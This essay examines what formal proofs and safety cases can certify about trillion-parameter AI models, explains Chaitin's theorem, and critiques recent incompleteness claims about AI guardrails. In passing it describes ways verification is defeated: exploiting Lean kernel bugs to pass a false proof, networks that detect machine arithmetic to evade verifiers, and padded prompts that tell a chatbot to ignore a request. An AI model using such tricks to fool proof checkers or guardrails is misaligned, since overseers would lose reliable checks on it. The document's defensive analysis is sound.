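# What formal verification and safety cases can certify about AI models far larger than their proofs

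## What it means to certify a model, and what "larger than the proof" means

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system, such as a program or chip, has a stated property. Unlike a test, which shows only how the system behaved in the cases someone tried, a proof covers every case that falls under its statement. Safety engineers also use a looser method called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation, and researchers have proposed both methods for artificial intelligence.

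The size of AI models makes them hard to verify formally or to cover with a safety case. A person or program must be able to check a proof or safety case from beginning to end, so it has to be reasonably short, while the largest models consist of trillions of numbers that no person chose. A short text can still establish some things about such a model with certainty, but not others. To tell which, we have to specify what we want to certify and what we mean by the model's size.

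### The model as a function

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses a large store of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training sets. After training, the parameters don't change, so in theory the same input always gives the same output. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the output is a probability for each token that might come next. A separate routine picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

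In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 for anyone to download. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) called it the largest open-weight model to date. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the network uses 104 billion for any one token. Verification research has mostly studied much smaller networks. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, puts the benchmark networks in the field's annual competition at a few hundred to a few million parameters, so Kimi K3 is roughly a million times larger than the largest of these.

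### Specifications, proofs and checkers

A proof about such a function requires a specification, which is an exact statement of the property to be proved. It usually pairs a precondition on the input with a postcondition on the output. For an image classifier, the precondition might be that every pixel is within one percent of its value in a given photograph, and the postcondition that the label is still "stop sign". Nobody has a comparable formula for "this answer does not help anyone build a weapon". Dolcetti and colleagues note that even identifying and defining the properties to verify is harder for models that generate text or images than for classifiers.

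A proof is written in a formal system, also called a theory, which is a precise language with axioms and rules of inference. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* requires a procedure that decides whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. A program called a proof checker can therefore decide whether a text is a valid proof. Checking a proof takes no ingenuity, however much it took to find, and the result doesn't depend on where the proof came from. In Lean, a widely used language for writing proofs and programs, the kernel does the final check. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that an arbitrarily complex program can search for a proof without having to be trusted, because the kernel still checks the proof it produces.

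A theory or verifier is sound if it proves only true statements, and complete if it proves every true statement of a given kind. Either property is easy to get alone, since a verifier that answers "unknown" to everything is sound, and one that approves everything is complete but useless. (Logicians often define a complete theory as one that, for each statement in its language, proves either the statement or its negation. For sound theories, the two definitions are equivalent.) Gödel's first theorem rules out completeness for any consistent theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic on whole numbers. Some other theories are complete, including the elementary theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication.

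Complete neural network verifiers translate the network and the negation of the specification into one set of constraints and search for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. Incomplete verifiers replace the network with a coarser description that allows everything the network can do and some things it cannot. This lets them handle larger networks, and they never miss a violation, but they can raise false alarms.

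### The trusted base

A proof's trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what it appears to mean, including the checker, the hardware and the specification. For example, the strictest check in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* compares the theorem with a trusted copy of its statement and runs the proof through several independently written kernels. According to the manual, even this check assumes that Lean's logic is sound, that the comparison tool and its sandbox work, that no bug affects all the kernels at once, and that the trusted statement contains no human error. Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but people must judge whether it is the statement they intended.

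The assumption about bugs failed in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance and which Lean accepted because of a flaw in its kernel. According to the developers' postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a small proof of "False", from which any statement follows, and a fix went out an hour after his report. More importantly, the release note, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), adds that an independent checker called nanoda did not share the flaw but had a different one, since repaired, and that Kumar showed one proof could exploit both. Six days earlier, the developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6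 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

These bugs give little reason to doubt an honest proof, since someone has to go out of their way to hit them. They matter more when the proof's author is a capable AI system with a reason to cheat, and Lean's manual lists unaligned AI among the situations that call for the strictest check. Using more checkers helps because a false proof then has to get past all of them, which is harder but, as Kumar showed, possible. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, wrote a checker in Lean itself that can recheck all of Lean's mathematical library and runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the original.

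Specifications fail in a more ordinary way by leaving things out. A team of AI agents wrote a version of the compression program zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which another AI agent attacked the code with some 105 million automatically generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a crash in the part that reads archive files, which had no specification, and a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, which belongs to the trusted base because every compiled Lean program depends on it.

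Neural network verifiers tend to reason about real numbers, while computers round. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that this rounding can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the order and precision of the machine's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to this attack. These networks were adversarial, and ordinary networks have no such switch, but they show that the model in a proof and the model on a server are the same function only if the proof accounts for the server's arithmetic.

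### Safety cases

A safety case also goes from claims to a conclusion, but it is built from different parts. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into objectives (what must hold for the system to be safe enough), arguments that the objectives hold, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the case is valid. The developer has the burden of proof, so the system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing.

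Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative safety case for a network of one trillion parameters that anyone with a free account can use. Its objective is to show that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk, which they define as a probability of at least one in ten million per year of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths. The argument is that the system is not capable enough to do such harm even if it tried. The evidence consists of test results, reports from outside attackers and consultations with experts. The developer must write a new case once better prompting, better tools or further training improve the system past a stated margin. Buhl and colleagues explicitly do not claim that such a case would be sufficient.

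The trillion parameters take up one line of that sketch, in the description of the system, and no step of the argument involves analysing them. The argument can be short because it rests on observed behaviour and judgement. No program can check the step from "the experts agreed on these red lines" to "the risk is below one in ten million". People disagree about how much of such an argument could be put into a formal system.

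### Four sizes

People who call a model larger than any proof about it may mean any of several quantities, which behave quite differently.

One measure of a model's size is the length of its description. Moonshot AI publishes Kimi K3's weights in a format that uses about four bits for each, for a total of roughly 11 trillion bits, or 1.4 terabytes. A proof about Kimi K3 has to identify it, either by including all the weights or by including a fingerprint of them, a string of perhaps 256 bits that a cryptographic function computes from the file. The fingerprint keeps the statement short but carries no usable information about how the model behaves. Somebody still has to run the whole file through the function to confirm that the model in use is the one in the theorem. The trusted base must also include the assumption that nobody can construct a second file with the same fingerprint. If the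 developer changes even one weight, the fingerprint changes and the theorem no longer covers the model in use.

The number of possible inputs is far larger. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens and accepts up to 1,048,576 of them at once, so the number of full-length text inputs has about 5.5 million digits. That is far too many to test one by one, but the number of inputs does not by itself rule out a proof. The zlib theorem holds for every file smaller than a gigabyte, and the number of such files has about 2.6 billion digits. Its proof covers them all at once because it is based on how the program works.

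We can measure a proof's length in symbols or in the work needed to check it, and a proof with few symbols can take a lot of work to check. A Lean proof can be a single word that makes the kernel run an arbitrarily long calculation. A fair measure of a certificate (the proof, bound or other object that a checker examines) has to include that work.

The last size to count is that of the axioms, which matters because provability is always relative to a system. Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory of whole numbers, has seven axioms. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory, has infinitely many, but a short program can recognise them all, so it makes sense to count the length of that program instead. A statement that one system cannot prove is trivially provable in another that adopts it as an axiom, as explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One could "prove" Kimi K3 harmless in a single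 line by assuming it, so the length of a proof means little until one has checked what the proof assumes.

### A table with a trillion entries

Two toy examples show how these sizes come apart. Suppose a program holds a table T of a trillion numbers. Given a position i, it looks up T[i] and clips the result to lie between 0 and 1:

f(i) = min(1, max(0, T[i])).

The claim is that f(i) lies between 0 and 1 for every i. The proof takes one line: max(0, T[i]) is at least 0 whatever T[i] is, so the smaller of that number and 1 is at least 0 and at most 1. The proof doesn't depend on the table's entries, so it requires neither the table nor a fingerprint of it, and it still holds if the entries change. It does assume that the entries are ordinary numbers. Computer arithmetic has a special value for "not a number", which some clipping routines return unchanged, so the proof still relies on the trusted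 base. Kimi K3 has properties of this kind. For example, every token it produces belongs to its vocabulary, because the routine that picks the token can choose only from that vocabulary.

Now suppose the table holds whole numbers, and the claim is that an even number of them are odd. Suppose also that a checker, given any certificate, accepts this claim for some table without reading entry 7. Adding 1 to entry 7 changes the count of odd entries by one, which makes the claim false. The checker still reads the same certificate and the same other entries, so it accepts the false claim and is not sound. The same argument applies to every entry, so a sound checker has to read the whole table before accepting.

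That argument is about arbitrary tables. If the table is known to contain only zeros, the number of odd entries is zero, which is even, and the proof is again one line. Such a table has many entries but little detail, since a short program can print it. (The length of the shortest program that prints a string is its Kolmogorov complexity.) The length of a proof therefore depends on how much of the object's detail matters to the property. The total amount of detail limits the proof's length only in simple cases like this one, where a single pass through the table is enough to check the property. Networks are harder, because their weights interact and a property may concern every possible input. Without some structure to exploit, a proof may have to go through the inputs case by case.

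The clipped table offers only limited reassurance. Its one-line proof exists because a programmer added the clip, and the property is weak because an output between 0 and 1 can still be wrong. Many of the properties people want from a language model seem to depend on a large share of what training put into the weights, though it is harder to say whether they do.

### Three different questions

"Can we verify AI?" combines at least three questions: whether one verifier can handle every model, whether a particular model can be certified, and whether a single output can be certified.

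A universal verifier must work on every possible model, including models built to defeat it, so a single failure is enough to rule it out. Certifying one particular model is much easier in principle, because the certifier can use any peculiarity of that model and can design it from the start so that a proof exists. For example, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its outputs stay between 0 and 1, but one line is enough to prove that the clipped table's outputs do. Impossibility theorems about universal verifiers therefore don't show that any particular model is impossible to certify, although people often read them that way.

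Checking a single output need not depend on the model's size. The Lean kernel checks a proof written by Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, exactly as it would check a student's. This works only where a checkable standard for the output exists, and every output must be checked separately, because one correct proof doesn't guarantee that the model's next output will be correct.

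## Chaitin's theorem and the idea that a small theory cannot prove a complex fact

Chaitin's theorem is correct, but the law it seemed to support is false in the form most people remember, which is that the more detail an object has, the more a theory must contain before it can prove anything about it. Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician then working in Buenos Aires, proposed a law of this kind alongside the theorem in the 1970s. The law is tempting because of examples like a table of a trillion zeros, which is easy to reason about because a short program can print it.

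### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, gives the example of the pattern 000101 repeated a million times. The string is six million bits long, but a program that prints it needs only the pattern, the number of repetitions and a loop. For a string without any pattern, the shortest program is essentially one that contains the whole string and prints it.

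K(x) depends on the programming language, but changing the language changes K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for a file of trillions of bits. Putting an interpreter in front of a program converts it from one language to another, and the interpreter has the same length whatever x is. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, compares this to a self-extracting archive, which carries its own decompression program.

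Most long strings are incompressible, simply because there are too few short programs. There are 2^n strings of n bits. The number of programs shorter than n − c bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1,

and each of them prints at most one string. At least 2^n − 2^(n−c) + 1 strings therefore have no program shorter than n − c bits, as Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, works out. With c = 10, this means that no program can save more than 10 bits on over 99.9 percent of the strings of any given length.

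The weights of a trained model are not a random string, and nobody knows their complexity. For Kimi K3 it is at most about 11 trillion bits, because a program that outputs the file can simply contain it. If a compression program shrinks the file, the upper bound falls. The post *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* describes how researchers use the compression program gzip this way to compare DNA sequences.

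However, failing to compress a file proves very little about its complexity. Before training, developers usually fill a network with numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a short program that expands a small seed into many random-looking numbers. An untrained network with a trillion parameters may therefore have a complexity of only some thousands of bits, though gzip could not compress it to anywhere near that size.

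### The theorem and its proof

One can prove that K(x) is small by running a short program that outputs x, but proving that K(x) is large is much harder. By Chaitin's theorem, any sound theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic has a number n such that the theory cannot prove "K(x) > n" for any specific string x, even though the statement is true of all but finitely many strings.

The proof uses a program that searches for proofs. For a fixed theory T and number n, the program goes through all possible texts in order of length and runs T's proof checker on each. When it finds a valid proof that K(x) > n for a specific string x, it prints x and stops.

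Most of this program stays the same whatever n is. The fixed part consists of the proof checker, T's axioms and the search loop, and we can call its length b. The program must also contain n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits. Since log₂ n grows far more slowly than n, every large enough n satisfies

b + log₂ n < n.

*Surprises in Logic* (Baez, 2016) gives essentially this inequality, with one more small constant for the code that joins the parts. For example, if b is 5,000, n = 5,100 is large enough, because the whole program is about 5,013 bits long.

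Now suppose that T proves "K(x) > 5,100" for some string x. The program will eventually find such a proof and print the string it is about. That string then has a program of about 5,013 bits, so its complexity is at most about 5,013. But T has proved that its complexity is over 5,100, and a sound theory proves only true statements. This is a contradiction, so T has no such proof and the program searches forever.

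Chaitin's proof closely resembles Berry's paradox, which Bédard states as "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". That phrase itself describes the number in nineteen syllables. The paradox depends on the vagueness of "described". Chaitin's proof turns the paradox into a theorem by replacing that word with "printed by a program", which has an exact meaning.

The proof only needs T to be consistent, which is a weaker assumption than soundness. If x did have a short program, T could prove this by working through the program's run step by step, so a T that also proved "K(x) > n" would contradict itself. The logician Harvey Friedman posted a version with this weaker assumption to a mailing list, and the philosopher Panu Raatikainen, who had insisted on soundness, conceded in his reply (Raatikainen (2001), *Re: Chaitin*). Coquand (2026), in *Auto formalisation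 of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem*, reports that the AI model Claude wrote a machine-checked proof of Chaitin's theorem in the proof language Agda, without Coquand writing any of the code.

To prove a lower bound "K(x) > n", a theory has to rule out every program of up to n bits as a way of printing x. It can rule out programs that stop with some other output, and programs that it can prove will run forever. But no procedure can identify every program that runs forever, so every theory of this kind leaves some of them unproven. The theory therefore cannot rule out that such a program will stop and print x. According to Raatikainen's *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (1998), the first such program sets the theory's limit.

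### How low the limit is

The smallest correct limit for a theory is called its characteristic constant, a term Raatikainen takes from the logician Michiel van Lambalgen. Baez notes that finding the constant's exact value may be impossible, but the length of the search program gives an upper bound.

Published figures for this limit are rough. Chaitin calculated that, for one version of the programming language LISP and a theory whose axioms fit into a LISP program of N bits, the limit is at most N + 2,359 bits. Bruce Smith, a programmer Baez asked, guessed a few thousand bytes, or tens of thousands of bits. Bédard suggests, as an illustration, that the complexity of ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all their work, "might be 5000" bits. Shen roughly estimates that the limit is at most 100,000 bits for most natural choices of theory and language.

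Even 100,000 bits is only about a hundred-millionth of the size of Kimi K3's weights. At four bits per weight, it is enough for 25,000 weights, fewer than many students' first neural networks have. The theorem therefore applies to small networks as well as large ones, and it gives no reason to think that verification suddenly fails at a trillion parameters.

Shen also points out that we can be practically certain a string is complex without being able to prove it. If we toss a coin a million times and record the results as a string of bits, the chance that the string has a complexity of 100,000 or less is under one in 2^899,999. Yet if Shen's estimate is right, ZFC can't prove that any particular string has a higher complexity, even though it can prove that nearly all strings of this length do.

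### Ten pounds of axioms

Chaitin drew a broader lesson from his theorem. In 1974 he wrote that, in some circumstances, one can reason that if a set of theorems contains t bits of information and the axioms contain fewer than t, the theorems cannot follow from the axioms. By 1982 he was describing this in terms of weight, and in a passage that Raatikainen quotes, he says he would like to be able to say that someone with "ten pounds of axioms and a twenty-pound theorem" cannot derive the theorem from the axioms. He called the idea a heuristic principle.

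Salehi (2023), in *Weighing Theories*, states the principle exactly. Let W be a rule that gives every theory and every sentence a number as its weight. The heuristic principle holds for W if, for every theory T and sentence S,

W(S) > W(T) implies that T does not prove S.

If a theory could not prove any sentence with much higher Kolmogorov complexity than its own, that would settle much of what anyone can certify about a large model. A sentence that spells out all of Kimi K3's weights is at least about as complex as the weights. So if their complexity is anywhere near 11 trillion bits, no theory that fits in a textbook could prove any such sentence, even a trivial one.

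It isn't true, and Chaitin himself published a simple counterexample in 1992. Let N be a number whose binary digits form a random string of a million bits. The equation

N + 1 = 1 + N,

written out in full, has a complexity of about a million bits, because any program that prints the equation needs only a small change to print N alone. But the equation follows in one step from the rule that x + y = y + x for all numbers, and a theory containing that rule can be very short.

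Don Fallis showed in 1996 that such cases are everywhere, in an argument that Salehi quotes. A theory of arithmetic proves infinitely many sentences, such as 1 = 1, 2 = 2 and so on. Only finitely many strings have a complexity below any given number. Every such theory therefore has infinitely many theorems that are more complex than the theory itself. (Fallis presented this as a refutation of Chaitin, apparently without knowing that Chaitin had made the same point four years earlier.)

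N can be a model's weights. A proof that a table of a trillion whole numbers has an even number of odd entries is long, but it needs less than a page of axioms.

Raatikainen argues that the metaphor of pounds confuses a sentence with what the sentence is about. He borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, that Boston has about 800,000 inhabitants while the word "Boston" has six letters. Chaitin's theorem compares the complexity of the text of the axioms with the complexity that a theorem ascribes to some object. If one instead compares the text of the axioms with the text of the theorem, N + 1 = 1 + N is a counterexample to the principle.

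In 1992 Chaitin still held that the principle was "basically correct", but he restated it in two ways, both of which Salehi quotes. The first version is that one can prove a theorem more complex than the axioms but cannot *know* that one has done so. The second, which Chaitin called "totally unobjectionable", is that axioms of complexity N cannot prove that a specific object has complexity substantially greater than N. The second version is correct, but as Salehi observes, it is just the incompleteness theorem again, so it preserves nothing of the claim about theorems in general.

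### What the characteristic constant measures

Van Lambalgen objected in 1989 that the characteristic constant does not measure how powerful a theory is, because a stronger theory may not be able to prove higher complexities. There is an infinite sequence of ever stronger theories between Peano arithmetic and set theory. Their constants are whole numbers that never decrease along the sequence and never exceed the constant of set theory, so from some point on they must all be equal, even though the theories keep getting stronger.

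Raatikainen adds examples in which a theory's complexity, strength and constant do not rise together. Adding many complicated definitions to Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory with seven axioms, makes the axioms far more complex, but the theory proves no new facts about numbers and its constant stays the same. Robinson arithmetic can also be extended with a finite list of true statements that certain programs never stop. With the right list, the extended theory still proves hardly any mathematics, but its constant is higher than that of second-order arithmetic, a theory strong enough for all ordinary mathematics.

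Shipman (2001), in *On Chaitin's theorems*, defends Chaitin's approach as by far the easiest way to prove incompleteness, and considers the link between strength and information important. But he concedes that some very strong theories seem to have much simpler axioms than much weaker ones.

Raatikainen's most surprising result is that a change of coding can reduce the constant to zero. He numbers all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and defines the complexity of an object as the number of the first program that prints it, instead of that program's length in bits. He allows any numbering that a program can translate to and from the standard one. Now take the program that searches a theory's proofs for one showing that some object has a complexity greater than 0, and give this program itself the number 0. If the search ever succeeded, the program would print the object, which would then have complexity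 0 after all. A sound theory therefore has no such proof, and its constant is 0. (The definition sounds circular, because the program searches for statements about a numbering that depends on the program, but a standard theorem about self-reference takes care of this.)

If one carries out this construction for ZFC, every weaker theory down to Robinson arithmetic also gets the constant 0. A numbering that starts with a long run of programs that do nothing can make the constant arbitrarily large.

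These numberings show that the constant depends heavily on the coding. Raatikainen grants that they are bizarre, and they don't show that the limit is zero for ordinary programming languages. K(x) is the same in all languages up to a fixed number of bits, but this doesn't remove the dependence, because the constant is itself a fixed number of bits, and the difference between two languages can be just as large.

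The length of a theory's axioms bounds its limit in only one direction. In any fixed language, a theory with short axioms has a low limit on the complexity it can prove, because its search program is short, but a theory with long axioms may have a low limit too. Raatikainen thinks the usual interpretation went wrong by treating the limit from Chaitin's proof, which is merely high enough, as the lowest possible one. To prove that Kimi K3's weights have a complexity above a trillion bits, supposing that they do, a theory would need something like a trillion bits of the right axioms, and the obvious way to get those is to assume the conclusion.

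### The search for a better weight

The heuristic principle might still be true for some other weight. In 2005 Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, proposed subtracting a sentence's length from its complexity:

δ(x) = K(x) − |x|,

where |x| is the length of x. This deals with N + 1 = 1 + N. The equation is complex only because it is long, so its δ stays below a fixed bound however large N is. Calude and Jürgensen then argued that for every sound theory containing arithmetic there is a bound that the δ of its theorems never exceeds, and concluded that any sentence above the bound is unprovable.

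Salehi refutes this with a single family of sentences. Take any sentence S and form the sentence "contradiction implies S", where the contradiction is some fixed short one. Every theory proves this, since anything follows from a contradiction. The new sentence is longer than S by a fixed number of symbols, p. Its complexity can be lower than that of S by at most another fixed number, q, because a program that prints the new sentence needs only a small change to print S. Therefore

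δ(contradiction implies S) ≥ δ(S) − p − q.

We can choose an S whose δ exceeds the theory's supposed bound by more than p + q. The δ of "contradiction implies S" then also exceeds the bound, so this statement should be unprovable, but every theory proves it.

This argument requires a sentence with a δ that high. Calude and Jürgensen believed that such sentences exist, but their proof gives some reason to doubt it. The proof derives the bound from the fact that theorems obey the grammar of the language, which false sentences also obey. If the bound holds for all grammatical sentences, no sentence exceeds it, and the result doesn't show that any sentence is unprovable. Either way, δ doesn't separate what a theory can prove from what it can't.

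More modest versions of the principle survive. Christopher Porter tried to vindicate Chaitin in 2021 and, according to Salehi, settled for the claim that more complex theories have "in general" greater power to prove things. Porter described this as significantly weaker than the heuristic principle. A general tendency can't show that any particular sentence is unprovable.

Salehi constructs weights for which the principle holds exactly. The simplest fixes a mathematical structure and gives a theory weight 0 if all its sentences are true in that structure and 1 otherwise. A sentence heavier than the theory is then false in a structure where all the axioms are true, so it can't follow from them. Mathematicians have long used such structures as counterexamples. For instance, matrix multiplication is associative but in general not commutative, so commutativity doesn't follow from associativity.

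A weight with only two values is not very informative, so Salehi also asks for one that gives two theories the same weight only if each proves everything the other does. He lists all sentences in a fixed order and adds 2^(−n) to a theory's weight whenever the theory proves the nth sentence, so a theory that proves more always weighs more. But we have to know what a theory proves before we can weigh it, so we can't learn anything new about what is provable from its weight.

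Salehi shows that no choice of weight that meets both of his conditions avoids this problem. A sentence is a logical truth exactly when its negation is equivalent to a contradiction. With such a weight, this happens exactly when the negation weighs the same as a contradiction. A program that computed the weights could therefore decide which sentences are logical truths, which no program can do for the logic in which mathematicians normally write their theories. Salehi knows of no unprovability result that used such a weight.

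### What this means for the weights of a large model

Chaitin's theorem does rule out proofs of some claims about a large model. Nobody can prove, from axioms of ordinary size, that a set of weights is incompressible, or even that its complexity exceeds a few tens of thousands of bits. An auditor who has looked for patterns in the weights and found none can't prove that there are none, since a short program that nobody has thought of might generate the whole file. For a similar reason, a theory cannot prove that a program much more complex than the theory is the shortest one that produces its output, a result Bédard sets as an exercise for his students.

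Other facts about the same weights remain provable. The notes *Incompressibility and Incompleteness* give the example of a simple theory proving whether a very complex number is odd or even. A theory can also prove what Kimi K3 computes for a given prompt by carrying out the arithmetic, although the proof would be enormous. It can also prove upper bounds on the weights' complexity, which researchers use to obtain guarantees about a model's error rate.

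The properties people want from a safe model, such as never helping to build a weapon, don't appear to have the form "K(x) > n". They may be unprovable for other reasons, or provable only at great length, but we can't tell that from the size of the weights. Deriving a limit on AI verification from Chaitin's theorem requires a further argument connecting the safety property to complexity, and theorems published in 2025 and 2026 are attempts to supply one.

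## The 2025 and 2026 theorems that AI safety verification is incomplete

Two recent papers try to derive a limit on AI verification from Chaitin's theorem. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that every set of guardrails, the rules and filters developers put around a chatbot, will let some harmful prompt through. Hasan (April 2026) argues that no fixed verifier can certify every AI output that complies with a policy. Both prove something true about Kolmogorov complexity, but neither conclusion about safety follows from it. Older arguments do establish a limit on verification, but that limit has little to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

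### Hasan's theorem

Hasan aims to show that AI verification would have a limit even with unlimited computing power. Researchers often attribute the difficulty to the number of cases to check and to how much a large model can express. Hasan encodes an input, an output and a policy as one string x, and writes P(x) for the claim that the output complies with the policy. He defines a verifier as any sound procedure that lists the cases it certifies, such as a program that searches through all the proofs in a theory and reports every x for which it finds a proof of P(x).

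Hasan assumes that compliant strings are plentiful, so that however large n is, some of them have a complexity above n. He then proves that for any sound theory T and any large enough n, T cannot prove

P(x) and K(x) > n

for any specific string x, although the statement is true of many strings. He concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity.

The theorem is correct, but it does not depend on what P is. A theory that proves "A and B" can also prove B alone, so a proof of "P(x) and K(x) > n" would give a proof of "K(x) > n", which Chaitin's theorem rules out. For the same reason, T cannot prove "7 is prime and K(x) > n", but this does not mean that T cannot prove that 7 is prime.

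A simple policy shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. Let P(x) be "the first bit of x is 0". Half of all strings of any given length comply. Among the compliant strings of a million bits, fewer than one in 500,000 has a complexity below 999,980 bits, by the same counting argument that shows most strings are incompressible. Yet T can prove P(x) for every compliant string from its first bit alone, so a verifier that reads that bit can certify them all, however complex, without making mistakes. T still can't prove that any of these strings is highly complex, but certifying them doesn't require such a proof.

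Hasan also makes a stronger claim, that a verifier cannot certify any compliant case whose complexity exceeds a certain threshold. Only finitely many strings have a complexity below any given threshold, so the claim implies that every sound verifier can certify only finitely many cases, even with unlimited time. The first-bit verifier is a counterexample, because it certifies infinitely many.

The conclusion does hold for some unusual policies. Suppose a policy requires a file of random bits to be incompressible. A proof that a long file complies would also prove that its complexity is high, so Chaitin's theorem would rule out such a proof. This argument would limit safety verification only if every compliant output had to be complex. Hasan makes the much weaker assumption that some compliant outputs are complex.

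### Attaching a proof to each output

As a remedy, Hasan suggests that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output, so the verifier only has to check the proof. This is sensible, because finding a proof can be far harder than checking one, but it wouldn't get around the barrier he describes.

His verifier may already use any proof in its theory, however long or hard to find. If the theory contains no proof of P(x), the AI system has none to attach. If it does contain one, a verifier that searches through all proofs will eventually find it without help. Attaching the proof saves a possibly long search, but it doesn't add to the cases the theory can certify. New axioms could add cases, but then somebody has to decide whether to trust the axioms.

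### Vassilev's theorem

In his paper, Apostol Vassilev, who works on the security of AI systems at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), considers an organisation with a policy Π about what users may ask a chatbot. Γ is the set of prompts that Π "deems unacceptable and blocks". A checker receives a statement and a proof, and accepts if the statement is true and the proof verifies it. His example statement is that a given prompt x is adversarial and unacceptable under Π.

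Vassilev first argues that Γ, the set of prompts that the guardrails block, is infinite. If Γ had a longest prompt, an attacker could put a harmless request about the weather in front of it, followed by an instruction to ignore that request. The new prompt is longer and asks for the same forbidden thing, so Vassilev counts it as a member of Γ too. But attackers add such padding to get past the guardrails, which may not block the new prompt. Vassilev treats "harmful" and "blocked" as the same thing, even though his paper is about harmful prompts that evade guardrails.

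Vassilev then picks the statement that the checker will fail to verify, "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n," which means K(x) > n. The proof is Chaitin's, except that the program searches only the prompts in Γ. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

The checker cannot verify that certain prompts have no short program. The proof does not settle whether the checker can verify that a prompt is harmful, and it gives no example of a prompt that gets past the guardrails. Every x in the proof belongs to Γ, so the guardrails have already blocked it. The search also has to go through Γ, which assumes there is a program that can recognise the blocked prompts.

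The conclusion is also false for some guardrails. A guardrail that blocks every prompt lets no harmful prompt through. The chatbot would be useless, but neither the theorem nor its proof requires harmless prompts to get through. A more practical example is a customer service bot that accepts only ten fixed questions. Finitely many rules can also block infinitely many prompts, since a single rule against one word does so.

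### The version for finite context windows

Real chatbots accept prompts only up to some length, so Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for a finite set of prompts. If some blocked prompt has no program of n bits or less, the original argument still applies. Otherwise, "K(x) > n" is false for every blocked prompt, so the checker accepts no proof of it, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied. But the theorem states that there is a *truth* the checker cannot verify, and in this case the checker only rejects falsehoods, as a sound checker should.

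The second case can easily arise. A prompt that fills Kimi K3's context window takes about 18 million bits to write down as tokens, so some program of roughly that length prints it. Vassilev's search program has to include the guardrail, or at least some way of telling which prompts it blocks. If the guardrail is a neural network with a billion parameters of four bits each, a search program that contains it is over four billion bits long, and n has to be larger still. No prompt that fits in the window is nearly that complex, so the proof doesn't produce any unprovable truth for this guardrail. It can produce one if the guardrail is a short list of rules and the window is long, but that truth is still about complexity.

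### What Vassilev wanted to show

Vassilev published the final version in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. Its abstract, as NIST lists it, no longer opens with the claim that the paper extends Gödel's theorem to AI, but the press announcement still did. NIST wrote in the announcement that some prompt can always get an AI system to ignore its guardrails, and the trade press repeated this, for example in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026).

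Vassilev's practical aim is to get organisations to stop treating AI security as something they can finish. In the announcement he recommends that they constantly try to break their own guardrails, make frequent updates, and prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make attacks require more resources than attackers have. He also points out that his proof doesn't show how to carry out an attack.

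This advice is good even without the theorem. His paper cites an attack that used ASCII art to get past guardrails on bomb-making, and a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. Those failures are much better evidence that current guardrails are weak than anything in the proof.

### When a checker can decide compliance

Verification is limited for some policies, depending on what the policy requires. If a program can decide compliance, meaning that for any x it eventually stops with the right answer, then even a theory as weak as Robinson arithmetic proves P(x) for every compliant x. This is because every computation that finishes has a formal derivation that records it, a fact that *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) attributes to Gödel. The proof may be extremely long, but it exists however complex x is. Many cases in Hasan's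 setting should be of this kind, because the input, the output and the policy are all finished texts.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a result close to the one Vassilev wanted, but for outputs instead of prompts. They call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if a program can decide which texts the policy forbids.

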